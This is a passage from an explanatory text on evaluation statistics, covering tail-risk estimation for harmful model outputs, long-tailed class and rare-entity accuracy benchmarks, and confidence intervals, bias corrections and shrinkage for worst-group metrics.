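If the line falls steeply, the model can do the tasks but not reliably, so checking its work and retrying may help. If the line is flat, retrying won't help on the tasks the model fails. The fully correlated model looks best in the table, but it doesn't help people who need one of the tasks it fails.

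When answers are graded, the worst-of-k and all-succeed scores differ. Suppose good answers score 80, poor ones score 40, and each answer independently has a 90% chance of being good. The mean is 76. At k = 8, all the answers are good 43% of the time, so the worst-of-8 score is 0.43 × 80 + 0.57 × 40 = 57. The all-succeed score is 43% if the pass mark is 50 and 100% if it is 30.

The expected worst of k answers is a spectral risk measure. For a single prompt, an answer at position p, counted from the worst, has weight k(1 − p)^(k−1), which never increases as answers get better. At k = 8, the worst tenth of answers carries 57% of the weight. Choosing k resembles choosing α, and a larger k puts more weight on the worst answers. But the benchmark takes an ordinary mean over prompts, so worst-of-k puts no extra weight on prompts where the model is always bad.

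If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs, raising 0.9 to the fourth power gives a 66% chance that it succeeds in all of k = 4 runs, but this method overestimates the true value on average. A better estimate is the share of all possible sets of four runs, drawn from the ten, that contain only successes. Here that is 126 out of 210, or 60%.

For harmful answers, a realistic k can be very large. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of requests, but 74% of requests led to at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random draws. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6% and 64%, so a test with one answer per request would have missed the difference between the two models.

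The scorer's mistakes also add up in a count of this kind. If an automatic judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would show at least one "harmful" answer even if the model never produced any. The probability of harm per answer is less sensitive to this error than the share of requests with at least one failure, but if the true probability were much lower than one in 10,000, most flagged answers would still be false positives.

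### Estimating very rare failures

A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 will probably not appear in 500 ordinary draws. Importance sampling draws from a substitute distribution in which the failure is more common. To correct for the change, it weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the substitute.

If the substitute makes every failing answer 2,000 times as likely, failures make up 20% of its output. About 100 of 500 draws will be failures, each with a weight of 1/2,000, so the estimate is 100 / (500 × 2,000), or one in 10,000, which is the true rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, such estimates matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws.

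The method works badly if the original model has a way of failing that the substitute seldom produces. Most runs then miss that kind of failure and underestimate the failure probability, while an occasional run includes one and gives it a very large weight. This is hard to check for the rarest events because the study's reference values came from 10,000 ordinary draws per request, which contain only one failure on average when the true probability is one in 10,000.

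This kind of importance sampling covers repeated answers to one prompt. Eshra and colleagues estimate the tail over prompts by breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If 10% of prompts produce a response longer than a first limit, 10% of those exceed a second limit and 30% of those exceed the final one, the probability of the final event is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. At each stage, the method makes new prompts by slightly changing those that passed the last limit. They report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But later prompts descend from a few earlier ones, so they carry less information than the same number of independent prompts. The starting distribution is also artificial, and the researchers say their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

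Extreme value theory goes further and extrapolates beyond the worst result observed. The evaluator chooses a high threshold u and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the losses above it. The share of losses above a more extreme level s is then

share above s = share above u × (1 + ξ(s − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excess losses and ξ, the tail index, sets the shape of the tail. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and very large losses stay fairly likely. When ξ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially, and when ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit.

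Small errors in ξ greatly change the estimated probability of extreme losses. If 5% of losses exceed u and σ = 1, the probability of a loss more than 10 above u is about one in 440,000 when ξ = 0 and about one in 2,400 when ξ = 0.28. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that extreme value theory can turn estimates for a set of test requests into accurate forecasts of average and worst-case harm on new ones, but the accuracy of such forecasts depends on how well the tail is fitted.

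### An apparent difference in tail shape that disappeared

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, asked whether the tail index reveals anything about language models that the mean and CVaR do not. The test used four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, and the classifier Detoxify gave each completion a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Before the full runs, Zhou fixed five conditions for comparing two models:

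1. The 95% interval for the difference in means lies within a narrow band around zero.
2. The same holds for CVaR at α = 10%, with a wider band.
3. Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
4. The generalised Pareto distribution passes a goodness-of-fit test for both models.
5. Each estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 at neighbouring thresholds.

The first two conditions require positive evidence that the models are alike, because a small sample can fail to show a real difference. A pair that meets all five conditions counts as different in shape only if the intervals for ξ do not overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10.

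A pilot with 2,000 prompts showed why the third condition is needed. It compared Qwen2.5-3B with a copy of the same model that received slightly noisy inputs. The estimates of ξ were 0.69 and 0.97, an apparent difference of 0.28, and both fits passed the goodness-of-fit test. But the threshold was set at the worst 5%, so each estimate used only 100 scores. The standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.26 for the difference, nearly as large as the difference. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of only 0.009.

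Those values near 0.9 were also misleading. On the full data, the estimates of ξ for all four models were between 0.91 and 1.21, which would indicate very heavy tails, but a score that can't exceed 1 cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense. Three of the four fits failed the goodness-of-fit test. For Mistral-Nemo, the largest model, many toxic completions scored just below 1, and moving the threshold from the worst 5% to the worst 1% changed the estimate of ξ from 1.21 to −1.01.

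Zhou then converted the scores to log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), which have no upper limit. At the 1% threshold all four fits passed, with ξ between −0.18 and 0, so the tails were light. Log-odds are a sensible choice for a classifier's probabilities, but they do not measure harm any more directly than the original scores. Any claim that a model's tail is heavy or light therefore needs to include the scale.

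The new scale produced another false lead. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 at the 3% threshold, which was enough to count as a finding, and an evaluator who checked only that threshold could have published it. But the pair failed the fifth condition because Qwen's estimate shifted too much at nearby thresholds.

In the final comparison, at the 1% threshold, only that same pair out of six was similar enough in mean and CVaR to compare. The two models' ξ values differed by 0.095, just below the required 0.10, and their intervals overlapped. This is weak evidence that the shapes are the same, because in simulations the procedure detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time, even with 1,570 scores above the threshold. The final comparison had about 300 such scores per model, fewer than the third condition requires, and Zhou chose its threshold after seeing the fits.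 A second score, based on each completion's improbability under another language model, failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model. For data like these, Zhou recommends the dominance tests of Nitsure and colleagues, which do not need an estimate of the tail's shape.

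## Rare classes and little-known entities

An evaluator can also sort test items by how common they are instead of by how badly the model does on them. In a long-tailed distribution, a few classes are very common and many are rare. Under Zipf's law, the standard example, a class's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the hundredth most common class is a hundredth as common as the first.

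If the sizes of 1,000 classes follow Zipf's law, the ten largest classes contain 39% of all items, the 100 largest contain 69%, and the 500 smallest contain 9%. A model that is right 90% of the time on the 500 largest classes and never right on the other 500 has an average accuracy of 82% but a macro-average of only 45%.

An input's rarity does not always predict its difficulty. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on PopQA, which has about 14,000 questions about people, places and works of varying fame. Accuracy was high on questions that asked which country something is in, however obscure the thing was, probably because names often indicate the country. In *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 correctly answered only 46% of the questions about the most popular entities in the benchmark.

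### Accuracy on rare classes

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*, introduced ImageNet-LT by removing images from ImageNet until the largest of its 1,000 classes had 1,280 training images and the smallest had 5. They reported accuracy separately for many-shot classes (more than 100 training images), medium-shot classes (20 to 100) and few-shot classes (fewer than 20). *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning* (2025) still uses this format.

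The ImageNet-LT test set has the same number of images for every class, so overall accuracy is a macro-average. In the training set, the 391 many-shot classes have 77% of the images and the 136 few-shot classes have 1.4%, according to *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020). The table gives some of the 2019 results, in per cent. The last column is a rough estimate of what accuracy would be if the test images had the same mix of classes as the training images.

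| Method | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | Overall | Training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40.9 | 10.7 | 0.4 | 20.9 | 33.8 |
| Lifted loss | 35.8 | 30.4 | 17.9 | 30.8 | 34.4 |
| Few-shot learning without forgetting | 40.9 | 22.1 | 15.0 | 28.4 | 36.5 |
| The researchers' own method | 43.2 | 35.1 | 18.5 | 35.6 | 41.1 |

Lifted loss does better than few-shot learning without forgetting on the balanced test set, but would do worse if the classes appeared in the same proportions as in the training data. Both rankings are valid, but a developer whose users mostly send examples of common classes should prefer the second ranking.

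These scores are now only of historical interest. *No One Left Behind* (Du and Wu, 2023) lists a method called PaCo that reaches 58.5% overall accuracy, partly thanks to a larger network, but 0% on its worst class. The three-way split can't show this because each bin averages over many classes.

The next table compares three invented models for a wildlife camera. The average is calculated as if animals appear in front of the camera as often as they do in the training data.

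| | Training images | Model 1 (%) | Model 2 (%) | Model 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 600 | 98 | 96 | 90 |
| Fox | 300 | 95 | 92 | 88 |
| Badger | 50 | 75 | 80 | 60 |
| Otter | 30 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Lynx | 12 | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| Wildcat | 8 | 20 | 60 | 55 |
| **Average accuracy** | | **92.5** | 91.1 | 86.1 |
| **Macro-average** | | 58.0 | **69.7** | 67.2 |
| **Few-shot accuracy** | | 25.0 | **65.0** | 57.5 |
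| **Harmonic mean** | | 39.8 | 52.3 | **63.8** |
| **Lowest class** | | 20 | 20 | **50** |

Each model comes first on at least one measure. Model 2 has the best few-shot accuracy but only 20% accuracy on otters, a medium-shot class. Du and Wu also found, on real data, that few-shot classes were not always the least accurate.

The harmonic mean is the number of classes divided by the sum of 1/accuracy over the classes, so one very low accuracy pulls it down sharply. *Reviving Undersampling for Long-Tailed Learning* (2024) places it in a family of means with an exponent p:

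M_p = ((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the class accuracies, and a lower p gives more weight to the worst classes. The ordinary mean has p = 1, the harmonic mean has p = −1, and the result approaches the lowest accuracy as p falls towards minus infinity. For two classes with accuracies of 10% and 90%, the ordinary mean is 50%, the harmonic mean is 18% and the minimum is 10%.

The choice of metric affects published rankings. On CIFAR100-LT, which has 100 classes, Du and Wu report that the method RIDE has a higher mean accuracy than LADE (48.6% against 44.4%), but LADE has a higher harmonic mean (32.6% against 23.9%) and a higher accuracy on its worst class (5% against 2%).

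The harmonic mean of per-class accuracies is zero if any class has an accuracy of zero. Du and Wu avoid this by replacing zeros with a small number, 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 classes, a single replaced zero limits the harmonic mean to 10%, and a replacement ten times smaller would limit it to 1%. The harmonic mean for a model that fails completely on any class therefore depends heavily on an arbitrary constant. Per-class accuracies also need enough test images, and Du and Wu leave out one popular dataset because it has only three per class.

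Object detection has a similar convention. *LVIS* (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019) introduced a dataset for finding and outlining objects from more than 1,000 categories. A category is rare if it appears in 1 to 10 training images, common if in 11 to 100, and frequent if in more than 100. Version 1.0 has 337 rare, 461 common and 405 frequent categories, according to *MosaicFusion* (2023). The score is average precision (AP), averaged over categories. Unlike per-class accuracy, AP falls when a detector reports objects that aren't there.

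The first LVIS baseline in 2019 had an average precision (AP) of 25.3 on frequent categories and 0.8 on rare ones. Some of that gap came from the detector's settings, which discarded any detection below a minimum confidence. The detector's confidence in rare categories was nearly always low. Removing the minimum and allowing more detections per image raised AP on rare categories to 3.4. Showing rare categories more often during training raised it further to 13.4 and lowered AP on frequent categories by less than a point. Moving to the largest network raised overall AP from 26.0 to 27.1 but did not improve AP on rare categories, so LVIS results need to be broken down by category frequency.

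### How often a fact appears in the training data

For a language model, the rare items are often facts about little-known people, places or works. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the rarity of a fact directly:

1. They ran software over 2.1 terabytes of training text to identify the people, places and things that each document mentions.
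2. They identified the main entity in each test question and in its answer. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, these are Dante and Florence.
3. They counted the documents that mention both, and called these the relevant documents.

The count is approximate. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. Even so, the count predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

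Two further tests give good evidence that frequency in the training data affects accuracy and isn't just a sign of easy questions. People who could see the source text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions, and accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents.

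Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer rare questions well. They assumed the training methods of 2022, and later models have improved faster than their estimate implied.

### Sorting facts by popularity

Most developers don't publish their training data, so evaluators usually estimate how well known an entity is. PopQA uses monthly views of the entity's Wikipedia page. On its 4,000 questions about the least viewed entities, a model with 6 billion parameters answered about 15% correctly, and the much larger GPT-3 answered 19% correctly. GPT-3's accuracy on all the questions was 35%.

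Head-to-Tail, a benchmark of about 18,000 questions, ranks entities by popularity, measured by votes or views where these exist and otherwise by the number of recorded facts or works. The head consists of the most popular entities that together account for a third of total popularity, the torso accounts for the next third, and the tail is the rest. On the film site IMDb, 767 titles make up the head and about 7.5 million make up the tail.

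The models could answer "unsure", so the benchmark separates wrong answers from missing ones.

| | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, correct | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4, wrong | 23.3% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, correct | 16.2% | 13.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, wrong | 30.3% | 33.0% | 38.6% |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 were both least accurate on the tail, but GPT-4 also gave fewer wrong answers there than on better-known entities because it declined to answer about two thirds of the tail questions. Llama 2 gave more wrong answers as entities became more obscure. Accuracy alone does not show this difference. Declining to answer only partly limited GPT-4's errors, since the share of its attempted answers that were wrong still rose from 37% in the head to 46% in the tail.

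### Models from 2025 and 2026

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asked whether recent models fail on obscure facts because they never stored them or because they can't retrieve them. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding text of the Wikipedia article. They counted it as recalled if the model usually answered correctly on each of four questions, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. The table gives their results for Gemini 3 Pro without search. The last row adds the reported gains from letting the model reason before answering.

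| | Most viewed fifth of pages | Least viewed fifth | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Stored facts recalled, no reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Stored facts recalled, with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

Reasoning closes about two fifths of the recall gap, and the researchers conclude that retrieval is now the main obstacle. The definitions favour that conclusion to some extent, because a model passes the storage test if either of two prompts works but passes the recall test only if it answers all four questions correctly. Scores on the lenient storage test also bunch near 100%, which makes the storage gap look small. All the facts come from Wikipedia, so even the least viewed fifth is fairly prominent.

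Storage capacity may still limit how well models recall more obscure facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on facts at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size, and newer open models did no better than older ones of the same size. When asked about a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name the person's field and one real piece of their work. The choice of questions may explain part of the relation with size, because Li dropped those that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right.

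In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced 39% of the reference facts about well-documented entities and 24% of those about poorly documented ones. Its precision hardly changed, at 79% and 76%, so on obscure entities it mostly left facts out instead of getting them wrong. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested little-known facts with several correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave at least one correct answer about 98% of the time but a complete answer only about half the time, so a metric that accepts any correct answer would miss most of its incomplete responses.

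Search tools help most where a model's own knowledge is limited. In the PopQA study, a small model with retrieved passages beat GPT-3 without them on questions about the least popular entities. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) similarly reports that, among current models, a smaller one with search substantially outperformed a larger one without it on short factual questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes obscure entities in its search test because models often can't answer questions about them from memory.

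Retrieval also turned correct answers into wrong ones on 10% of PopQA questions, usually because the retrieved passage did not contain the answer. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on facts that had recently changed. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its family, was 93.5% accurate with its own web search and 23.3% accurate on open questions without search. In just over half of its searches, it answered from the short extracts in the results without opening a page. Across the models in a controlled version of the test, answers based only on extracts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened and cited a page.

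Those facts were recent rather than obscure, so the study doesn't show how much of the popularity gap remains when a model can search. The gap is probably much smaller when a clear source exists, but it may stay large for entities that have few pages about them or share a name with something better known.

### What counts as rare

An item can be rare in the training data, in the test set, in use or in the world, and an item that is rare in one is often common in another. ImageNet-LT's few-shot classes are rare only in the training data, because the researchers removed many of their training images. They have as many test images as any other class, and some may be everyday objects. A product launched last week is absent from the training data but may come up in thousands of questions a day. A disease that is rare in the world can be common at a specialist clinic.

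How often a class or entity appears in the training data helps explain why a model fails on it, while how often it comes up in use shows how many people the failure affects. Sun and colleagues note that the major search engines and language model providers don't publish their query logs, so outsiders can only estimate frequency in use.

Page views are a convenient substitute for both, but they can mislead:

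- **They change over time.** Mallen and colleagues give this as a limitation of their own measure. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) sorts natural disasters, among other things, by page views, and a disaster can draw most of its readers in a few weeks.
- **They describe the entity, not the fact.** Millions of people may read about an actor without learning where the actor's father was born. Kandpal and colleagues found that counts of the question's entity alone did not predict accuracy when the question and answer entities seldom appeared together.
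- **They miss whatever Wikipedia leaves out.** *LLMpedia* had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles, and *LLMpedia* (2026) reports that Wikipedia covered only 57% of the subjects in a random sample.

Li found that another measure, citation count, did not reliably predict which researchers a model could identify. The cutoffs also differ between studies. The tail in Head-to-Tail contains more than 99.9% of film titles, whereas *KARLA* (2026) uses the PopQA entities with fewer than 100 page views a week. Two tail accuracies are comparable only if they use the same measure and cutoff.

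### Ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers

Obscure entities often share a name with famous ones. One Head-to-Tail question asks who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title. This is an error because the question gives the year. Without the year, the benchmark would be wrong to reject Palahniuk. Li removed questions about people with common names to avoid this kind of ambiguity.

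Image labels can be ambiguous too. Gupta and colleagues point out that a toy deer is both a toy and a deer, so a detector that reports "deer" would lose points if the only label were "toy". LVIS therefore scores each category only on images that people have checked for that category.

Reference answers about obscure entities may also be less reliable, since fewer people check them. If 2% of the reference answers were wrong for famous entities and 10% for obscure ones, a model that always gave the true answer would score 98% on famous entities and 90% on obscure ones, a gap caused entirely by the benchmark. Incomplete records have the same effect. PopQA accepts only answers listed in the Wikidata database, so if the database lists only one of a person's two occupations, a model that names the other is marked wrong. An evaluator should check a sample of the model's errors by hand at each level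 of popularity before attributing a popularity gap to the model.

### Whether rare items matter

One objection to all these measures is that rare items matter little because they are rare. Under the conditions given in the first section, average accuracy already weights them correctly, and a macro-average over thousands of classes weights them far too heavily.

But rare items can together make up a large share of the total. Head-to-Tail defines its tail as the least popular entities that together account for a third of all popularity. If people asked about entities in proportion to their popularity, a third of their questions would concern the tail. Under Zipf's law with 1,000 classes, however, the rarest half of the classes makes up only 9% of items. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the distribution and the cutoff.

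Performance on rare items also matters because most users will meet one. If 2% of requests concern obscure entities and a user makes 100 requests, the chance that at least one is about such an entity is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If the model is wrong on 40% of these requests, 55% of users will get at least one wrong answer about an obscure entity.

This calculation assumes that every user is equally likely to ask about obscure things. If all such requests came from the same 2% of users, those users would each get about 40 wrong answers per 100 requests and everyone else would get none. In both cases, the average is 0.8 of these errors per 100 requests. The reply therefore shows that rare failures can affect many people, but not that they deserve more weight than the average gives them. The case for extra weight is stronger when the errors fall repeatedly on the same people, such as speakers of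 a small language or patients with a rare disease. An evaluator can find out whether this is happening only by breaking down the results by user.

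## Estimating worst-group and tail metrics from limited data

Worst-group and tail metrics depend on a small part of the data, which makes them imprecise and often biased. In the 1,000-item example, the model got 10 of the 20 items in group C right, so its worst-group accuracy was 50%. But a 95% confidence interval for the group's true accuracy, meaning the share the model would get right on an unlimited supply of similar items, runs from about 30% to 70%. The interval for average accuracy, which uses all 1,000 items, is much narrower, from 93.6% to 96.3%.

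### Intervals and sample sizes

The intervals above are Wilson intervals. For a measured accuracy a on n items, the two ends are

(a + z²/2n ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The textbook interval, a ± 1.96√(a(1 − a)/n), relies on a normal approximation. It gives a similar answer for group C, 28% to 72%, but it breaks down near 0% and 100%. If the model had got all 20 items right, the textbook interval would have had no width at all, while the Wilson interval would have run from 84% to 100%.

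*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that textbook 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with 15 to 100 items and also recommends Wilson intervals for right-or-wrong scores. Arawjo strongly advises against the bootstrap at these sizes. The bootstrap repeatedly redraws items from the sample, with replacement, and uses the spread of the resulting scores as an interval, which was too narrow nearly everywhere in the simulations.

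Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for the ten night-time recordings in group B. The model got two of those ten right. The Wilson interval for its accuracy on them runs from 6% to 51% and overlaps group C's, so the data do not show which of the two groups the model does worse on.

These intervals assume independent items. Twenty X-rays of four patients carry less information than one X-ray from each of twenty patients, so an interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

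For planning, the textbook formula is accurate enough. To estimate an accuracy a to within a margin m either way, an evaluator needs about

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / m²

items. At 90% accuracy and a margin of 3 percentage points, that is 384 items per group. A group that makes up 2% of the data would supply 384 items only in a random test set of about 19,200. It is usually cheaper to collect extra items from the small groups and reweight them when calculating the average. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

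### Why the lowest score is too low and the sample CVaR too optimistic

Suppose a model is truly 90% accurate on each of ten groups, and an evaluator tests 100 items from each. Some groups will score above 90% by luck and some below, and the lowest of the ten scores will average about 85%. With 25 items per group, it will average about 80%. Even with 400 items per group, the average will be more than two points below the true 90%.

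The measured minimum is never above any single group's measured accuracy, so its expected value can't exceed any group's expected value. Writing â_k for the measured accuracy of group k and a_k for the true one,

E[min(â₁, …, â_K)] ≤ min(E[â₁], …, E[â_K]) = min(a₁, …, a_K)

The bias is largest when many small groups have similar accuracies. It is negligible in the 1,000-item example because group C's accuracy is so far below the others that another group would hardly ever score lower by chance. The problem in that example is that the interval is wide.

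The same inequality produces the opposite error for CVaR. In the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, CVaR is the minimum of an expected value over thresholds c. The plug-in estimate replaces the expected value with a sample average and picks the c that minimises it on that sample. Hence

E[min over c of the sample average] ≤ min over c of E[the sample average] = CVaR

Both estimates are too low on average. For an accuracy that is pessimistic, but for a loss it is optimistic.

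The size of the CVaR bias depends on the tail of the loss distribution. If losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the true CVaR at α = 5% is 4.00. The plug-in estimate averages 3.60 with 20 items and 3.90 with 100. At 100 items, its standard deviation is about 0.6, much larger than its bias of 0.10. The bias is greater when large losses are rare. If 1% of items have a loss of 100 and the rest have none, the true CVaR at α = 1% is 100, but a sample of 100 items contains no such loss 37% of the time, and the plug-in estimate is then 0.

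Troop (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, also attributes the failure of sample averages far into the tail to having too few observations there. Troop instead fits a generalised Pareto distribution and corrects for the bias that the choice of threshold introduces. This gave better estimates in experiments, but it relies on the fitted shape of the tail, and Zhou's false leads with language models show how unstable that shape can be.

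### Measures of disparity are too high

Sampling noise also inflates the measured gap between the best and worst groups. In the example of ten equally good groups with 100 items each, the best measured accuracy exceeds the worst by about nine points on average, although the true gap is zero.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups, including the best-to-worst gap, the ratio and the variance between groups. They simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups. All six measures were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups because each group was smaller. A developer who compared 15 age groups with 40 language groups could therefore wrongly conclude that a model's performance varies more across languages than across ages, even if the true variation is the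 same.

The variance is the easiest measure to correct, because its bias has an exact formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average of the groups' squared standard errors

If a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of ten groups of 100 items, each group's squared standard error is 0.9 × 0.1 / 100 = 0.0009, so the measured accuracies will have a standard deviation of about three percentage points even though the groups don't differ. Lum and colleagues subtract an estimate of this sampling variance from the observed variance between groups and set any negative result to zero.

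The correction fails if the evaluator bootstraps it to get an interval. The bootstrap treats the measured accuracies as true and adds a second round of sampling noise to the noise they already contain. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much within each bootstrap sample. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true variance in simulations with 100 groups and 5,000 people.

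| True accuracies | Group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80% | All 50 | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| All 80% | 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| 10% to 90% | All 50 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| 10% to 90% | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Correcting the variance estimate can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict which people in the Adult census dataset earned more than $50,000, then compared its true positive rate across race and age groups. The uncorrected intervals for the variance excluded zero, which suggests a clear disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. This doesn't show that the model treats the groups equally, because some groups were tiny; the oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test data. The corrected variance also doesn't identify the worst group or estimate its accuracy.

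### Testing many groups

If an evaluator calculates 95% intervals for ten independent groups, all ten will contain the true values only about 60% of the time. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the allowed 5% error by the number of groups. With three groups, each interval needs a confidence level of 98.3%, and the interval for group C widens to 26–74%.

Intervals corrected in this way also give an interval for worst-group accuracy. If every group's true accuracy lies within its interval, the true worst-group accuracy lies between the lowest lower end and the lowest upper end. In the example, both ends come from group C, so the interval for worst-group accuracy is 26% to 74%. The method works even when groups overlap, because the Bonferroni correction does not require independence.

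Some methods are less strict but still limit the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The Holm method, which Sutariya and Petersen use in their toolbox, compares the smallest of K p-values with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Romano-Wolf method uses resampling to account for correlations between tests, which helps when groups share members. Arawjo recommends it only for at least 30 items, because it is unstable with fewer.

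In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) applied the Romano-Wolf method to 158 groups of intensive care patients. The study scored each group on how much two models' AUCs differed and on how many of its patients died. Cardiac patients aged 80 or over ranked first, with a score of 0.307, but there were too few of them to support a firm finding. Cardiac patients of all ages scored 0.193, with an interval of 0.163 to 0.223, and were the only group that was both statistically distinguishable and large enough.

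Held-out confirmation avoids the bias from picking the lowest score. The evaluator finds the group with the lowest measured accuracy in one half of the data, then measures that group's accuracy in the other half. The second measurement is unbiased for the chosen group, but that group may not be the one with the lowest true accuracy, so on average the result overestimates worst-group accuracy. The plain minimum underestimates it on average, so the true value lies between the averages of the two estimates.

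A held-out estimate of CVaR works the same way. If the evaluator fits the threshold c on one half of the data and applies the formula to the other half, the estimate is too high on average, because the formula's expected value at any fixed c is at least the CVaR. In both cases, splitting the data makes the interval about 40% wider, because it uses only half the items.

### Borrowing information from other groups

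Collecting more items is the safest remedy but may not be possible. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, drew a test set of 5,000 hospital admissions of diabetes patients. It contained 2,689 women, 620 women over 80 and 6 Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of gender, age and race had fewer than 25 items.

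Shrinkage moves each group's measured accuracy towards the overall level, and moves the noisiest measurements furthest:

shrunken estimate = overall level + w × (measured accuracy − overall level)

w = τ² / (τ² + squared standard error)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true accuracies. Suppose the overall level is 85%, τ is 10 points, and a group of 20 items scores 50% with a standard error of 8 points. Then w is 0.61 and the shrunken estimate is 64%. With 100 items and the same score, w would be 0.89 and the estimate would be 54%.

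Shrinkage assumes that the groups are similar enough for data from the others to improve the estimate for each one. It usually reduces the total error over all groups, but it can increase the error for a group whose true accuracy is far from the others', which is the kind of group a worst-group metric is meant to find. Even when the assumption holds, the lowest shrunken estimate tends to be above the true minimum because, by the same inequality as before, the expected minimum can't exceed the lowest expected accuracy.

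Regression can borrow data across groups more selectively. An estimate for older Hispanic women, for example, can draw more on other older patients and other Hispanic patients than on everyone else. *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) fits a second model that describes how the tested model's scores depend on the true label, the patient's group and other attributes, then calculates AUC and similar metrics from scores simulated with the second model. In each of six simulated settings, at least one version of the second model gave more accurate estimates than direct calculation, and the gains were largest for the smallest groups.

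When attributes interacted but the second model assumed they didn't, its AUC estimates were much worse than direct ones, even for some of the larger groups. Miller and colleagues recommend checking how well the second model predicts held-out scores, and calculating AUC directly if it predicts them poorly.

Herlihy and colleagues instead fit a regression to the group metrics. Their model includes a term for each attribute value, a term for each full combination and some explanatory features, such as earlier hospital visits. A penalty shrinks the terms towards zero. With no penalty, the method returns the directly measured values, and with a very large one it gives every group the same estimate. They use cross-validation to choose a penalty in between.

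On the diabetes data, this method and two simpler forms of shrinkage were substantially more accurate than direct calculation or the method of Miller and colleagues. The regression tended to do best on small groups. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Those from Miller and colleagues' method were even narrower but missed the true value too often.

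Even with this help, the intervals for the false negative rate were so wide that Herlihy and colleagues treat their failure to detect variation between groups as inconclusive rather than as evidence of equality.

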